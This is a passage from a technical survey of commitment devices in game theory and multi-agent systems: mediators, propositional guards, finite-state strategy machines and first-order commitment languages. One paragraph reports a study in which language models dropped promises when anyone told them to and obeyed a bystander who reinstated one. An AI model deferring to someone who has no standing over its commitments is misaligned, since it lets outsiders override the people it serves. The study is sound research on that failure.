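The same construction works for any target distribution over outcomes. When everyone delegates, the mediator draws an outcome from the target. When one player stays out, the mediator has the others play whatever holds that player to its security level. Staying out then gives a player at most its security level, so delegating is an equilibrium exactly when the target gives every player at least its security level. With complete information, a mediator who can punish can therefore achieve every feasible, individually rational payoff, the same set as in the commitment folk theorem.

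In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator can achieve the uneven target (4, 1.5) by tossing the coin itself, without sealed envelopes. In Chicken, it can have both drivers yield every time, because a driver who doesn't use the mediator faces an opponent who dares, and so gets at most 2. With more than two players, the mediator can also coordinate the punishers, who would otherwise need a lottery of their own.

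The following table gives the highest payoff that both players can get at once, on average, in the three games above.

| Template | What players bind themselves to | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Moulin and Vial's game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlating signal | Nothing | 1 | 5¼ | 3 |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium | Following the advice | 1 | 5¼ | 4½ |
| Mediator who can punish | Letting the mediator act, including against those who stay out | 3 | 6 | 4½ |

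Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg explain that every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, and every coarse correlated equilibrium is individually rational, but that each converse fails in some games.

A mediator can reduce total cost far more than a signal can. In an example from Davis and colleagues, the owners of ten computing jobs each choose between two machines. The first machine always costs a job 1.1. The second costs nothing unless all ten jobs use it, in which case it costs each of them 1. The second machine is cheaper for each job whatever the others do, so without a mediator all ten use it, at a total cost of 10, and no signal can change that. A mediator can pick one job at random to use the first machine, for a total cost of 1.1, and commit to putting all the delegated jobs on the second machine if anyone stays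 out. Delegating then costs each owner 0.11 on average, while staying out costs at least 1.

Davis and colleagues trace this to Monderer and Tennenholtz's theorem that in any symmetric game, where all players are in the same position, some mediated equilibrium achieves the highest possible total payoff. The mediator randomizes among the best outcomes so that everyone gets the same average payoff. That average can't be below the security level, because players who all played to guarantee their security level would each get at least that much, and the highest possible total is no smaller than theirs.

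Without symmetry, the best overall outcome may be worse for one player than what that player can guarantee alone. Suppose a small job of size 1 and a large one of size 2.41 share two machines. The delay on the fast machine equals its load, and the delay on the slow machine is 3.83 times its load. Total delay, weighted by job size, is lowest when the small job goes to the slow machine, where it waits 3.83. But its owner can always choose the fast machine and wait at most 3.41, even if the large job is there too. The owner therefore refuses, and the mediator can do no better than to put both jobs on the fast machine, which raises the weighted total by about 21%. Davis and colleagues prove that this is the worst case for two jobs and two machines whose delay is proportional to load.

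In some games, no mediator can change the outcome. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg describe two drivers who can each pay *c* for parking or risk a ticket of *t*. An inspector tickets only the first violator found. If *t* is more than 2*c*, the drivers' combined costs exceed 2*c* whenever either fails to pay. At least one of them would then be worse off than by paying, and would reject any agreement to cheat. A regulator who fears collusion can therefore prevent it without a fine large enough to make paying the dominant action. Agents hoping to improve on an equilibrium have reason to check the region of possible agreements before building a mediator.

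Carrying out a threat can also hurt the punishers. It doesn't in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the punisher would choose the punishing action anyway. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) describes a restaurant game where it does. Players reserve tables, and a restaurant with too many reservations turns some of them away. To punish a player who did not delegate, the mediator sends all the others to the same restaurant, so most of them may go without dinner too. In equilibrium everyone delegates and nobody is punished, but a single player who fails to delegate, out of stubbornness or by mistake, triggers the punishment. A designer can rule out threats that hurt the punishers, but the mediator can then support fewer outcomes, a set somewhere between the coarse correlated equilibria and the full region.

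### Groups that leave together

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating alone, but several players may still gain by deviating together. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both players gain if they leave mutual defection together. An equilibrium is strong if no group of players, of any size, can change its actions so that every member gains. A strong mediated equilibrium is a strong equilibrium of the game with the mediator. Mutual delegation in the table above is one, because a player who leaves alone gets at most 1, and no outcome gives both players more than 3.

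Strong equilibria rarely exist in ordinary games, and Monderer and Tennenholtz proposed mediators largely to create them. Tennenholtz reports two existence results for symmetric games. One is that every balanced symmetric game has a strong mediated equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff. A game is balanced, roughly, if the players can divide the total payoff so that no group could do better on its own.

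The second result drops that requirement but protects only against groups of up to *k* players. If the number of players is divisible by *k*! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*), there is a mediated equilibrium that resists all such groups and again maximizes the total. With ten players, this guarantees protection against pairs but not groups of three, because 10 is divisible by 2 but not by 6. Tennenholtz notes that the Israeli parliament has 120 members, which is 5!, so any symmetric game among them has a mediated equilibrium that resists groups of up to five. When *k*! does not divide the number of players, such an equilibrium may or may not exist.

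Deterring group deviations makes the template much longer. To deter single deviations among twenty players, the designer needs 21 entries, one for when everyone delegates and one for each player who might stay out. To deter groups, the mediator may need an entry for each of the more than one million possible sets of delegates. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which trains mediators instead of calculating their rules, notes that this growth makes strong mediated equilibria hard to find.

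Better information can make a mediator more effective. *Routing Mediators*, by Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, compares mediators that have different information when they act, and identifies a natural class that can bring about fair, efficient outcomes that are stable against group deviations.

### What the designer must know and whom the players must trust

All these templates require a full list of the players and their actions, because the device names an action for each player. They differ in how precisely the designer must know the payoffs. Under the best signal for Chicken, a player told to yield gets the same average payoff, 4⅔, from yielding or daring. If daring against a yielding opponent were worth 7.5 instead of 7, the player would dare. The device with three equally likely outcomes gives a lower average payoff, but players would still follow it despite that error, since a player told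 to yield would average 4 from yielding and only 3¾ from daring.

The mediator's rule for the Prisoner's Dilemma requires less precise knowledge of the payoffs. It works for any payoffs that make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, such as those in Tennenholtz's example, where mutual cooperation gives each player 4 and defecting against a cooperator gives 6. The designer must still know which action is cooperation and which is defection. In other games, the designer must also know the payoffs well enough to find the harshest punishment and check that every player prefers the target outcome to it.

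The players must trust whoever runs the device to use the announced odds and keep each recommendation private. If a player in Chicken learned that both had been told to yield, it would dare instead. Kalai and colleagues point out that players don't need an impartial outsider if they have a suitable system of devices to generate the signals. A coarse correlated equilibrium also needs someone to make the players follow advice they dislike.

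A mediator needs the most trust, because it controls the players' actions. It has to know who actually delegated, follow its rule even when punishment does harm, and avoid playing for itself or taking bribes, a danger that Sun and colleagues stress. Even a mediator that follows its rule may not serve everyone. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, argue for mediating the design of AI agents to promote social welfare. But Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg start from the worry that a platform or cartel could use the same power to keep prices high, harming people outside the game.

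## Propositional conditions on what the others do

Players who don't want to hand their actions to a mediator can write their own conditions. Propositional logic is the simplest language for this, and its conditions are easy to read and compare. Its weakness is that promises can depend on each other in a circle. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, as already seen, two promises to match each other are consistent with both players cooperating and with both defecting.

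### Guards and coherent outcomes

Van der Hoek and colleagues represent a player's plan as a tree that forks in two at every round. Each branch has a transition guard, a condition that must be true for the player to take that branch, and the two guards at a fork are negations of each other. A one-round game has only one fork, so a single guard is enough to specify the plan. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the player cooperates if the guard is true and defects if it is false.

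An encounter is a set of players, each with its available actions and one plan. An outcome of the encounter is coherent if every player's action agrees with its guard. Let *c*₁ stand for "player 1 cooperates" and *c*₂ for "player 2 cooperates", and suppose player 1's guard is *c*₂ and player 2's guard is *c*₁. The outcome (C, C) is coherent because both guards are true and both players cooperate. (D, D) is also coherent, because both guards are false and both players defect. (C, D) is not coherent, because player 1 cooperates although its guard is false. The same is true of (D, C) with the players swapped.

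| Player 1 cooperates exactly when | Player 2 cooperates exactly when | Coherent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| always | never | (C, D) |
| always | *c*₁ | (C, C) |
| *c*₂ | *c*₁ | (C, C), (D, D) |
| *c*₂ | not *c*₁ | none |
| *c*₁ and *c*₂ | *c*₁ or *c*₂ | (C, C), (D, C), (D, D) |
| *c*₁ | *c*₂ | all four |

If both players' guards are constant ("always" or "never"), exactly one outcome is coherent, because each player has simply chosen an action. The last two rows arise because a guard may mention the player's own action. A player that promises to cooperate exactly when it cooperates has promised nothing, and a player that promises to cooperate exactly when it defects cannot keep its promise.

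If guards mention only the other player's action, each player has four to choose from: always, never, match and mismatch. Twelve of the sixteen possible pairs have exactly one coherent outcome. In the other four, both guards are conditional; two of these pairs have two coherent outcomes and two have none.

Coherence does not depend on payoffs, so two matching players may end up at (D, D) even though both prefer (C, C). Matching still protects a player from the worst result, cooperating while the other defects, because that outcome is not coherent.

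The same definitions work for larger groups. Suppose five committee members each promise to vote yes exactly when everybody does. The only coherent outcomes are that all five vote yes or all five vote no. The same is true if they all promise to vote yes exactly when a majority does. If three of them use the majority condition and two use the unanimity condition, there is a third coherent outcome, in which the three vote yes and the two vote no.

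### Different wording, same promise

Unlike programs that compare texts, guards are not sensitive to wording. If player 2 replaces *c*₁ with "it is not the case that player 1 does not cooperate", the coherent outcomes stay the same, because coherence depends only on whether the guard is true in each outcome. The players can check whether any two guards are equivalent by comparing their truth tables. No such check exists for programs in general.

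Wordings that look equivalent can behave differently. Van der Hoek and colleagues consider a player who cooperates exactly when the statement "if I cooperate, the other cooperates" is true. If both players adopt this guard, (C, C) is the only coherent outcome under their definition, although they write that (C, C) and (D, D) both remain coherent. In classical logic, an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true, so a defecting player's guard is true and that player should have cooperated.

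The guard fits no outcome in which its owner defects, so there is no coherent outcome against an opponent who always defects. A matching player would simply defect in that case, so the guard is not a clear improvement on matching.

### Where the circle comes from

A guard that depends on the other player's action cannot be evaluated until that action is settled. If each player's guard depends on the other's action, neither can be evaluated first. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by having devices respond to each other's identity, which is settled before anyone acts. Guards that refer to actions have no such starting point unless the players' conditions happen to supply one.

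Van der Hoek and colleagues give a condition under which a one-round game has exactly one coherent outcome. It requires that there be no cycles in the graph that has an arrow from one player to another whenever the second player's guard mentions the first player's action. The proof shows how to find the outcome. Some player's guard must depend on nobody, so that player's action is fixed. This fixes the actions of players whose guards depend only on that player, and so on until everyone has an action. The condition is not necessary, because there is also a single coherent outcome when both players use the guard from the previous example, even though each guard mentions both actions.

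In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the uniqueness condition excludes the only pair of promises that makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium when players choose their promises simultaneously. Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, study one-round promises that react to the others' actions and show that both players must promise to match. If player 1 always cooperates and player 2 matches, (C, C) is the only coherent outcome, but player 2 would gain by switching to "never" and getting 5.

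Non-circular promises produce an equilibrium in every game. Gudmundsson and Hougaard construct it by ordering the players and letting each react only to those before it, as if they moved in turn. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players still defect.

### Breaking the circle

Players who want to keep mutual promises need a rule for cases where the promises don't determine an outcome. One option is a default payoff, such as the worst in the game, which Bastianello and Ismail use. They treat two matching promises as an agreement on (C, C), since both players prefer it to (D, D).

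They also examine a milder default based on averages, under which the exact payoffs start to matter. Suppose player 1 matches. Player 2 gets 3 if it matches too. If it mismatches, no outcome is coherent, so the rule averages player 2's payoffs over every outcome in which at least one player keeps its promise. All four outcomes qualify, so player 2 gets (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4, or 2.25, and prefers to match. But if defecting against a cooperator gave 10 instead of 5, the average would be 3.5, and player 2 would do better by making the promises contradict each other.

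A harsh default has the opposite fault in larger groups, where it supports too many outcomes. Gudmundsson and Hougaard prove that even with three players it can sustain any outcome, if each player has at least three actions. They regard the promises this requires as artificial, and suggest that players restrict themselves to safe ones. A promise is safe if, whatever the others do, the promised reaction gives the player at least as much as it could guarantee itself by choosing a single action. Matching is safe in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it yields either 3 or 1, and no single action guarantees more than 1. However, some games have no equilibrium in safe promises.

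Another option is an outside selector, which collects the promises and picks a coherent outcome by a published rule. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler et al., 2023) proposes one for climate policy. Each country passes a law stating how much it will cut emissions depending on what the others do. A country may promise larger cuts when others cut more, but not smaller ones. This restriction ensures that a single largest set of cuts is compatible with all the laws, and that set becomes binding.

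In their example, country A passes a law offering to cut 1 gigatonne of carbon a year for every 2 gigatonnes cut globally, up to 10. Countries B, C and D each pass a law offering to cut 8 if the global total is at least 30. Cuts of 10, 8, 8 and 8 total 34 and meet every condition, so they take effect. Making no cuts would also satisfy all four laws, which is why the mechanism needs a rule that picks the largest cuts. If D had not passed its law and no country besides A, B and C made cuts, the total could not exceed 26, so B and C would owe nothing and A would have nothing to match.

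The same idea works in the Prisoner's Dilemma if cooperation counts as the higher action. Mismatching is then forbidden, which leaves "always", "never" and "match". Every pair of these promises has a coherent outcome. Only two "match" promises have more than one, and the selector then picks (C, C). Neither player can gain by changing its promise from "match", so three guards and a simple selector are enough to reach (3, 3). Unlike a mediator, this selector doesn't have to carry out punishments, because the guards already include them.

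The selector's rule still affects the result. When Heitzig and colleagues trained software agents to use the mechanism, the agents sometimes cut emissions by more than was optimal, so the researchers added a variant in which the order of a country's offers sets priorities. In a simple test game, the agents did significantly better than without negotiation but did not reach the equilibria that theory predicts. The researchers suspect that the learning algorithm caused this shortfall.

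Gudmundsson and Hougaard describe how smart contracts could act as the selector for joint investments. Each player deposits money and submits a rule, and a coordinating contract computes a coherent outcome, makes the payments and returns the rest. For public goods, they recommend that each player match the average investment of the others, rounded down. If one of three players following this rule switches to investing nothing, each of the other two can invest at most half as much as the other. Both can meet this condition only by investing zero, so the free rider gets nothing.

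A commitment language can also change what "if" means. In ordinary logic, "if you act, I act" and "if I act, you act" do not together imply that anyone acts. *Contract agreements via logic* (Bartoletti, Cimoli and colleagues, 2013) uses a logic with an additional "contractual" implication, under which the two promises do imply both actions. The paper starts from a familiar problem in trade, where a party that waits for the other to perform first is protected, but nothing happens if both wait. Under the contractual reading, a party acts in exchange for the other's *promise* to act, so neither has to wait.

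The same pair of promises can have different results in other logics. Van der Hoek and colleagues translate guards into logic programs, which are lists of if-then rules. Under the standard interpretation of such programs, two matching promises leave both players' actions undecided. The researchers recover the two coherent outcomes only after adding a rule that each player must take exactly one action. The same two promises can therefore yield mutual cooperation, two possible outcomes or no decision, so players who write conditions on actions have to agree on how to interpret them as well as on the wording.

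### What guards can reach and what they leave out

Gudmundsson and Hougaard, like Bastianello and Ismail, prove that a language in which two players commit to reactions to each other's actions can support any single outcome that gives each player at least what it can guarantee with a definite action. Each player promises to play its part if the other does, and otherwise to choose the action that hurts the other most.

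This is less than the commitment folk theorem allows, because these promises include no lotteries. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they can produce (3, 3) and (1, 1), but not the uneven target (4, 1.5). The floor can also be lower than the security level. In Matching Pennies, any definite choice of heads or tails risks a loss of 1, while a coin toss guarantees an expected payoff of 0. In every equilibrium in definite promises, one player is certain to lose.

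Guards also cannot refer to how the other player decides. A matching guard treats an opponent who always cooperates the same as one who cooperates only in return. The flexible lawyer in the divorce example could distinguish the two. A player who wants to reward only conditional cooperators needs a language that can refer to the other player's promise.

A guard in a one-round interaction has no past actions to refer to. With several rounds, it can refer to them, but each formula has a fixed length, so it can count defections only up to a limit chosen in advance.

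Finally, a propositional formula cannot generalize over all players or all amounts, so it has to list each case. Van der Hoek and colleagues write "a majority votes yes" by listing every group that would form a bare majority, which takes ten groups of three for five voters and 352,716 groups of eleven for 21 voters. Cleverer formulas are shorter, but they still have to mention every voter, and someone must rewrite them when a new voter joins. Long lists of conditions also make it harder to check whether any coherent outcome exists.

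### Social commitments

Engineers who build systems of interacting software agents use propositional promises for a different purpose, to specify protocols such as the steps of a purchase by stating who owes what to whom. *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* (Singh, 2008) writes such a social commitment as C(debtor, creditor, condition, promise). For example, a pharmacy may promise a customer that it will deliver medicine if the customer pays and shows a prescription.

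Reasoning rules update the commitment as events occur. Once the customer shows the prescription, the pharmacy is committed to delivering if the customer pays. Once the customer has also paid, the commitment becomes unconditional, and delivery discharges it. Singh recommends conditions that stay true once they become true, such as "the payment has been made", so that delayed messages do not change what anyone owes.

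Singh proves that sets of these rules are sound and complete, meaning they yield exactly the conclusions that hold in every model satisfying the corresponding constraints. The theorems do not involve payoffs or equilibria, so nothing about reach follows from them. Singh notes that business protocols often pair commitments so that each party's promise is the other's condition. Under the rules, a commitment becomes unconditional only when its condition holds, so one party still has to act first.

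Naming the creditor helps settle who may cancel a promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) starts from the principle that this right depends on a person's role in the commitment, not their rank, and tests language models in simulated workplace chats. Smaller models kept promises that the creditor had released them from. Larger models, and those that reason before answering, dropped promises when anyone directly told them to. Nearly all the models obeyed a bystander who reinstated a promise. Giving the models the rule stopped them from deferring too much, and an agent could keep the necessary record in its own ledger.

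Purely propositional commitments work poorly when the same parties trade repeatedly. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (2019) describes a buyer and seller who make many purchases, several of which may be open at once. Each accepted offer creates a separate commitment with its own identifier, item and price. A single proposition such as "the buyer has paid" does not show which purchase was paid for, and a separate proposition for each purchase would require the parties to list every possible purchase in advance.

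## Finite-state machines for repeated play

Players who meet repeatedly can avoid circular promises by reacting to each other's earlier actions, which are already settled. A finite-state machine is a simple way to express such promises. Its main limit is memory, because it keeps no record of the past beyond its current state.

### How a strategy machine works

Each state of a machine has an action attached, and the other player's latest action decides which state comes next. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives tit-for-tat and a harsher strategy called grim trigger as examples. Both have two states and start in "friendly":

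| Machine | State | Action | Next state if the other plays C | Next state if the other plays D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | friendly | C | friendly | hostile |
| | hostile | D | friendly | hostile |
| Grim trigger | friendly | C | friendly | hostile |
| | hostile | D | hostile | hostile |

The only difference is in the last row. Tit-for-tat forgives a player who cooperates again, and grim trigger never does.

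Any two machines produce exactly one course of play, because their starting states determine the first actions, these determine the next states, and so on. Two machines with *m*₁ and *m*₂ states have only *m*₁ × *m*₂ pairs of states, so a pair must eventually recur, and play then repeats in a cycle. For example, if one tit-for-tat machine starts by cooperating and the other by defecting, they take turns defecting forever, and each averages 2.5 per round instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

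### How patient the players must be

Let the discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to a payoff one round later. It can also stand for the probability that there is another round. Against grim trigger, a player who always cooperates gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 5 once and then at most 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

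3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ,

which means δ ≥ ½. The comparison is the same in every round, so waiting to defect doesn't help. Two grim triggers therefore sustain cooperation whenever the next round counts at least half as much as the current one.

Milder punishments require more patience. Against tit-for-tat, a player can defect once, accept 0 in the next round and then return to cooperation. This is unprofitable only if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, so δ must be at least ⅔. Rubinstein also describes a four-state machine that punishes a defection for three rounds and then forgives it. In the running example, this machine deters defection only if δ is at least about 0.54.

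Binding players to their machines is useful even when they are this patient and each machine is a best reply to the other, because a player may not want to carry out the punishment. Suppose one of two tit-for-tat players defects once by mistake. If the other retaliates, they begin to take turns defecting, and the retaliating player gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Forgiving the mistake would give it 3 in every round, which is better whenever δ is above ⅔. Players patient enough for tit-for-tat to deter them would therefore rather forgive, except when δ is exactly ⅔, but a player bound to its machine retaliates anyway.

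Machines can also reach, without a lottery, the uneven target (4, 1.5), which propositional promises could not. Player 2 always cooperates while player 1 alternates between cooperating and defecting. Each machine needs three states: one for odd rounds, one for even rounds, and one that defects forever if the other player breaks the pattern. Player 2 is most tempted to defect in the rounds when both should cooperate, and it keeps cooperating only if δ is at least about 0.84.

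Rubinstein notes that if players care only about their long-run average payoff, finite machines can support every individually rational payoff produced by repeating a fixed list of outcomes. For players who discount future payoffs, *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* (2010) cites Ehud Kalai and William Stanford's theorem that finite machines can come as close as desired to the payoffs of any equilibrium in which every threat is worth carrying out. Restricting players to finite machines therefore excludes almost none of these payoffs, as long as the number of states is not limited.

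### Limits on the number of states

A limit can help the players. Suppose they play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly 100 times. Nothing follows the last round, so both defect in it. Cooperation in round 99 then earns no reward, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

A machine that cooperates until the last round and then defects needs at least 100 states. While the other player cooperates, a machine with 99 states must return to an earlier state by round 100, and from then on it repeats what it has already done. If it has cooperated so far, it will cooperate to the end. Defecting against grim trigger in round 99 or earlier gains 2 but loses at least 2 afterwards. Two grim triggers are therefore an equilibrium if neither player can use more than 99 states.

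*Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Neyman, 1985) showed that cooperation is possible in equilibrium even when the machines are large enough to count the rounds. For any whole number *k* and a sufficiently large number of rounds *T*, suppose both limits on machine size lie between *T*<sup>1/*k*</sup> and *T*<sup>*k*</sup>. There is then an equilibrium in which the players choose their machines at random and their average payoffs are within 1/*k* of those from mutual cooperation.

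Neyman's survey *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* gives a later version with weaker conditions. Both limits must grow as the game gets longer, but only the smaller one has to stay below exponential growth in *T*. The equilibrium payoffs then come to include every feasible, individually rational payoff of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players can use machines with at least *e*<sup>*cT*</sup> states, where the constant *c* depends on the game, the limits no longer matter and mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome. These theorems describe what happens as games become very long, so a designer cannot use them to decide how many states to allow in a game of 100 rounds.

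The relative size of the machines can also change the security level. In Matching Pennies, a deterministic machine can imitate a fair coin by following a long, randomly chosen sequence, but the sequence eventually repeats. Neyman reports Elchanan Ben-Porath's result that an opponent cannot exploit the repetition in the long run if its number of states grows more slowly than exponentially in the first player's. An opponent with exponentially more states can work out the sequence and win nearly every round. Against such an opponent, an agent that relies on its usual security level may accept a worse deal than it expects.

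### When states have a cost

Rubinstein assumes that players prefer the higher average payoff and, between machines with equal payoffs, the one with fewer states. Under this assumption, two players using grim trigger are not in equilibrium. Neither ever enters the state that defects, so each can drop it and always cooperate. If one player does, the other gains by defecting. Rubinstein's solution concept also lets players drop a state later in the game if they no longer need it, and under it permanent cooperation is impossible.

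*The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Abreu and Rubinstein, 1988) keeps this preference but lets players choose a machine only once, at the start. In symmetric games with two actions per player, all equilibrium payoffs then lie on one of the two diagonals of the payoff table. In the running example, either the players always take the same action and get equal payoffs, or they always take different actions and their payoffs add up to 5. No equilibrium reaches the target (4, 1.5), because its payoffs are unequal and add up to 5.5.

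Mutual cooperation is still possible if the machines use their punishing states at the beginning. For example, a three-state machine can defect for two rounds and then cooperate. It advances only if the other player also defects in those two rounds, and any later defection sends it back to the start. Two such machines defect twice and then cooperate forever, for a long-run average of 3 each. Neither player can drop a state, because a smaller machine could not count the two opening rounds. A player who always defects averages (5 + 1 + 1)/3, or 2⅓.

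*Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2018) shows that the diagonal restriction depends on two assumptions in Abreu and Rubinstein's model: players will add any number of states for any gain in payoff, however small, and they do not choose machines at random. Hernández and Solan instead subtract a small amount from a player's payoff for each state and allow random choice of machines. As that amount approaches zero, the players can again reach every feasible payoff pair that gives each of them more than the other can hold them to without randomizing, including (4, 1.5). The machines first carry out their punishments, then play a long predetermined sequence, and finally settle into the target pattern, reusing states from the sequence. Because the machines are chosen at random, neither player knows which states the other is reusing, so a deviation is likely to be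 detected.

Chen (2010), in *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium*, instead assumes that a player simplifies its machine only if the resulting pair is still an equilibrium. Under this assumption, two grim triggers stay as they are, because if one player dropped its hostile state, the other would have a reason to defect. The assumption is reasonable for commitments that the other side can inspect. A player who publishes a machine without a punishment can expect the other to exploit it, so the simplification is not worthwhile.

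### The best machine to commit to

If one player, the leader, commits to a machine and the other, the follower, chooses a reply, the leader can look for the machine that gives it the highest payoff. *Optimal Machine Strategies to Commit to in Two-Person Repeated Games* (Zuo and Tang, 2015) uses a linear program to find it. In the running example with long-run average payoffs, the leader chooses how often each of the four outcomes occurs to maximize its own average while keeping the follower's at least 1.

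The leader can average at most the 4⅓ already calculated, which requires (C, C) a third of the time and (D, C) the rest. A four-state machine can achieve this by repeating C, D, D while the follower cooperates and defecting forever once the follower defects. The follower is then indifferent between complying and defecting, so a cautious leader would cooperate slightly more often.

Zuo and Tang also study a leader whose machine can record more history than the follower's. This leader can identify the follower's machine by trial and error and then exploit it. A player can also gain such power with little memory. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) describes the "zero-determinant" strategies of William Press and Freeman Dyson, which give one player in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma considerable control over linear combinations of the expected payoffs. These strategies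 randomize and need to remember only the previous round.

*Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (2022) explains that algorithms for infinitely repeated games do not carry over directly to games with a fixed last round.

### What a finite memory cannot hold

Neyman's survey gives an exact way to count the states a strategy needs. After each possible history, the strategy specifies how to respond to everything that might happen next. The smallest machine that implements the strategy has one state for each different set of these responses.

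Van der Hoek and colleagues count *k* + 1 states for a strategy that cooperates until the other player has defected *k* times and then defects forever. The machine needs one state for each number of past defections from 0 to *k* − 1, and one for punishment. Raising *k* from 99 to 100 therefore adds a state, although the policy hardly changes.

Their own guards can express the same thing in a single formula. The guards use temporal logic, which adds expressions such as "in the previous round", "at some time in the past" and "at some time in the future" to propositional logic. Tit-for-tat cooperates if "this is the first round, or the other cooperated in the previous round". Grim trigger defects if "the other defected at some time in the past". To count three defections, the player nests this condition, requiring that the other defected at some time, at another time before that, and at a third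 time before that. The plan then needs only a cooperative part and a hostile part, however large *k* is, but the formula gets longer as *k* grows.

No finite machine can implement the policy of answering each defection with exactly two defections. Suppose a player uses a machine with *N* states, and the other player defects *N* times in a row and cooperates from then on. The machine has made *N* − 1 of the 2*N* required defections by the time the other player starts cooperating, so it must defect for exactly *N* + 1 more rounds and then stop. If it defects in all of those rounds, it must enter some state twice, because it has only *N* states. It will then repeat the same defections for as long as the other player cooperates.

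Van der Hoek and colleagues point out that finite plans with temporal guards cannot express this policy either. A program can do it with one variable that counts the defections it still has to make. A designer could also cap this count at, say, ten and return to a finite machine, but an opponent who had reached the cap could defect again without drawing further defections in response.

Temporal guards can refer to the future, and van der Hoek and colleagues leave open how a machine could represent such guards. One of their examples is a promise to defect if the other player defects at any time, past, present or future. Against grim trigger, this promise has two coherent outcomes. In one, both players always cooperate. In the other, the player who made the promise defects in the first round because grim trigger will defect later, and grim trigger defects from the second round on because of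 that first defection. A machine cannot make such a promise, so it cannot create this circular dependence.

### Compiling promises into machines

Engineers also use finite-state machines to specify who may do what at each step of a transaction. Yolum and Singh's *Commitment Machines* discusses NetBill, a protocol for selling digital goods. In a simplified version, the customer requests a quote, the merchant sends one, the customer accepts, the merchant delivers encrypted goods, the customer pays, and the merchant sends a receipt with the key. A machine with seven states can enforce this order. But it would also prevent the merchant from sending an unsolicited quote or delivering software on a try-before-you-buy basis, although neither action breaks a promise.

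Yolum and Singh therefore start from the promises. A commitment machine lists the meanings a state can have, such as "the merchant has delivered the goods and will send a receipt if the customer pays". It also lists the effect of each action and the meanings in which the transaction may end. It does not list transitions, because an agent can infer them. Adding a meaning for goods delivered before acceptance allows a try-before-you-buy sale, and adding one for acceptance before a quote allows for a customer who trusts the merchant on price.

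Agents can do this reasoning as they go or compile the commitment machine into an ordinary finite-state machine beforehand. The compiler turns each listed meaning into a state. It then adds a transition for an action if the new meaning follows from the old one and the action's effect, is not already implied by the old one, and is the strongest listed meaning that meets both conditions. If the listed meanings are "nothing yet", "offer", "acceptance" and "offer and acceptance", the merchant's offer and the customer's acceptance can come in either order, and both orders lead to the same state.

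After compilation, an agent follows the table without logical inference and needs only constant memory. Yolum and Singh prove that the compiled machine is deterministic and never allows a course of action that the original promises ruled out. However, it may omit legitimate ones. If the list included "offer" and "acceptance" but not their combination, an acceptance after an offer would have no strongest meaning to lead to, so the compiler would leave out that transition.

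The remedy is to add the missing combinations. Yolum and Singh say the resulting number of states is at most the number of meanings times the number of actions, but this bound is too low when parties can keep many promises in any order. Ten independent promises have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of kept and unkept, and a machine that tracks them all needs a state for each.

The compiled machine also loses the reasons behind its transitions, so an agent that reaches an unlisted situation cannot work out from the table what it owes. The parties can start only from the beginning, whereas the original lets them start from any state whose commitments they accept. Even in the original, the reasoning rules cover only creating and discharging commitments, although Yolum and Singh also define operations for canceling, delegating and releasing them. The original's meanings also cannot express relations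 in time, such as deadlines.

A machine can also represent each party's side of an agreement. *Automata for Specifying and Orchestrating Service Contracts* (Basile, Degano and Ferrari, 2016) models each software service as a machine whose transitions are offers and requests, then combines these into one machine for the whole group. The services are in agreement if they can reach the end with an offer matching every request. A coordinator then blocks the paths that would leave a request unmet, and the method identifies which services are liable for those failures. A looser version lets a request come before the matching offer, as a kind of debt, so two services that each want to receive before giving can still agree.

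The way the machines are combined can decide who benefits. In one example, Mary offers a toy that Bill and John both request, and whichever of them has his machine combined with Mary's first gets it. Basile and colleagues also define a second way of combining machines that breaks up existing groups whenever another machine joins, so either Bill or John may get the toy regardless of the order.

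## First-order contracts that refer to other contracts

The variables in a first-order promise can stand for any buyer, price or date, so engineers use them to write one promise that covers many transactions. Peters and Szentes use first-order logic more ambitiously, to write contracts whose terms depend on the text of other contracts.

### One promise for many purchases

*A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* (Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh, 2013) gives each social commitment a list of variables, such as an amount and a transaction number, to distinguish repeated purchases. Each set of values is a separate instance of the commitment with its own status. The paper's rules can also do arithmetic, so a payment of $6 followed by one of $4 counts as a payment of $10. A customer can settle two orders with one payment, and a merchant can limit a refund to the amount it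 received.

The quantifiers "for all" and "there is" are easy to get wrong. Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Cupid*, a paper that introduces a language for such commitments, work through several versions of a merchant's promise to deliver goods for payment:

| Wording | What the merchant has promised |
|---|---|
| For all prices and all items, if the customer pays the price, the merchant delivers the item | To deliver every item there is in return for one payment |
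| For every price there is an item such that, if the customer pays the price, the merchant delivers the item | To deliver something, but not necessarily what the customer paid for |
| For all prices and all items, if the customer pays the price for the item, the merchant delivers it | To deliver whatever the customer wants at whatever price the customer chooses |
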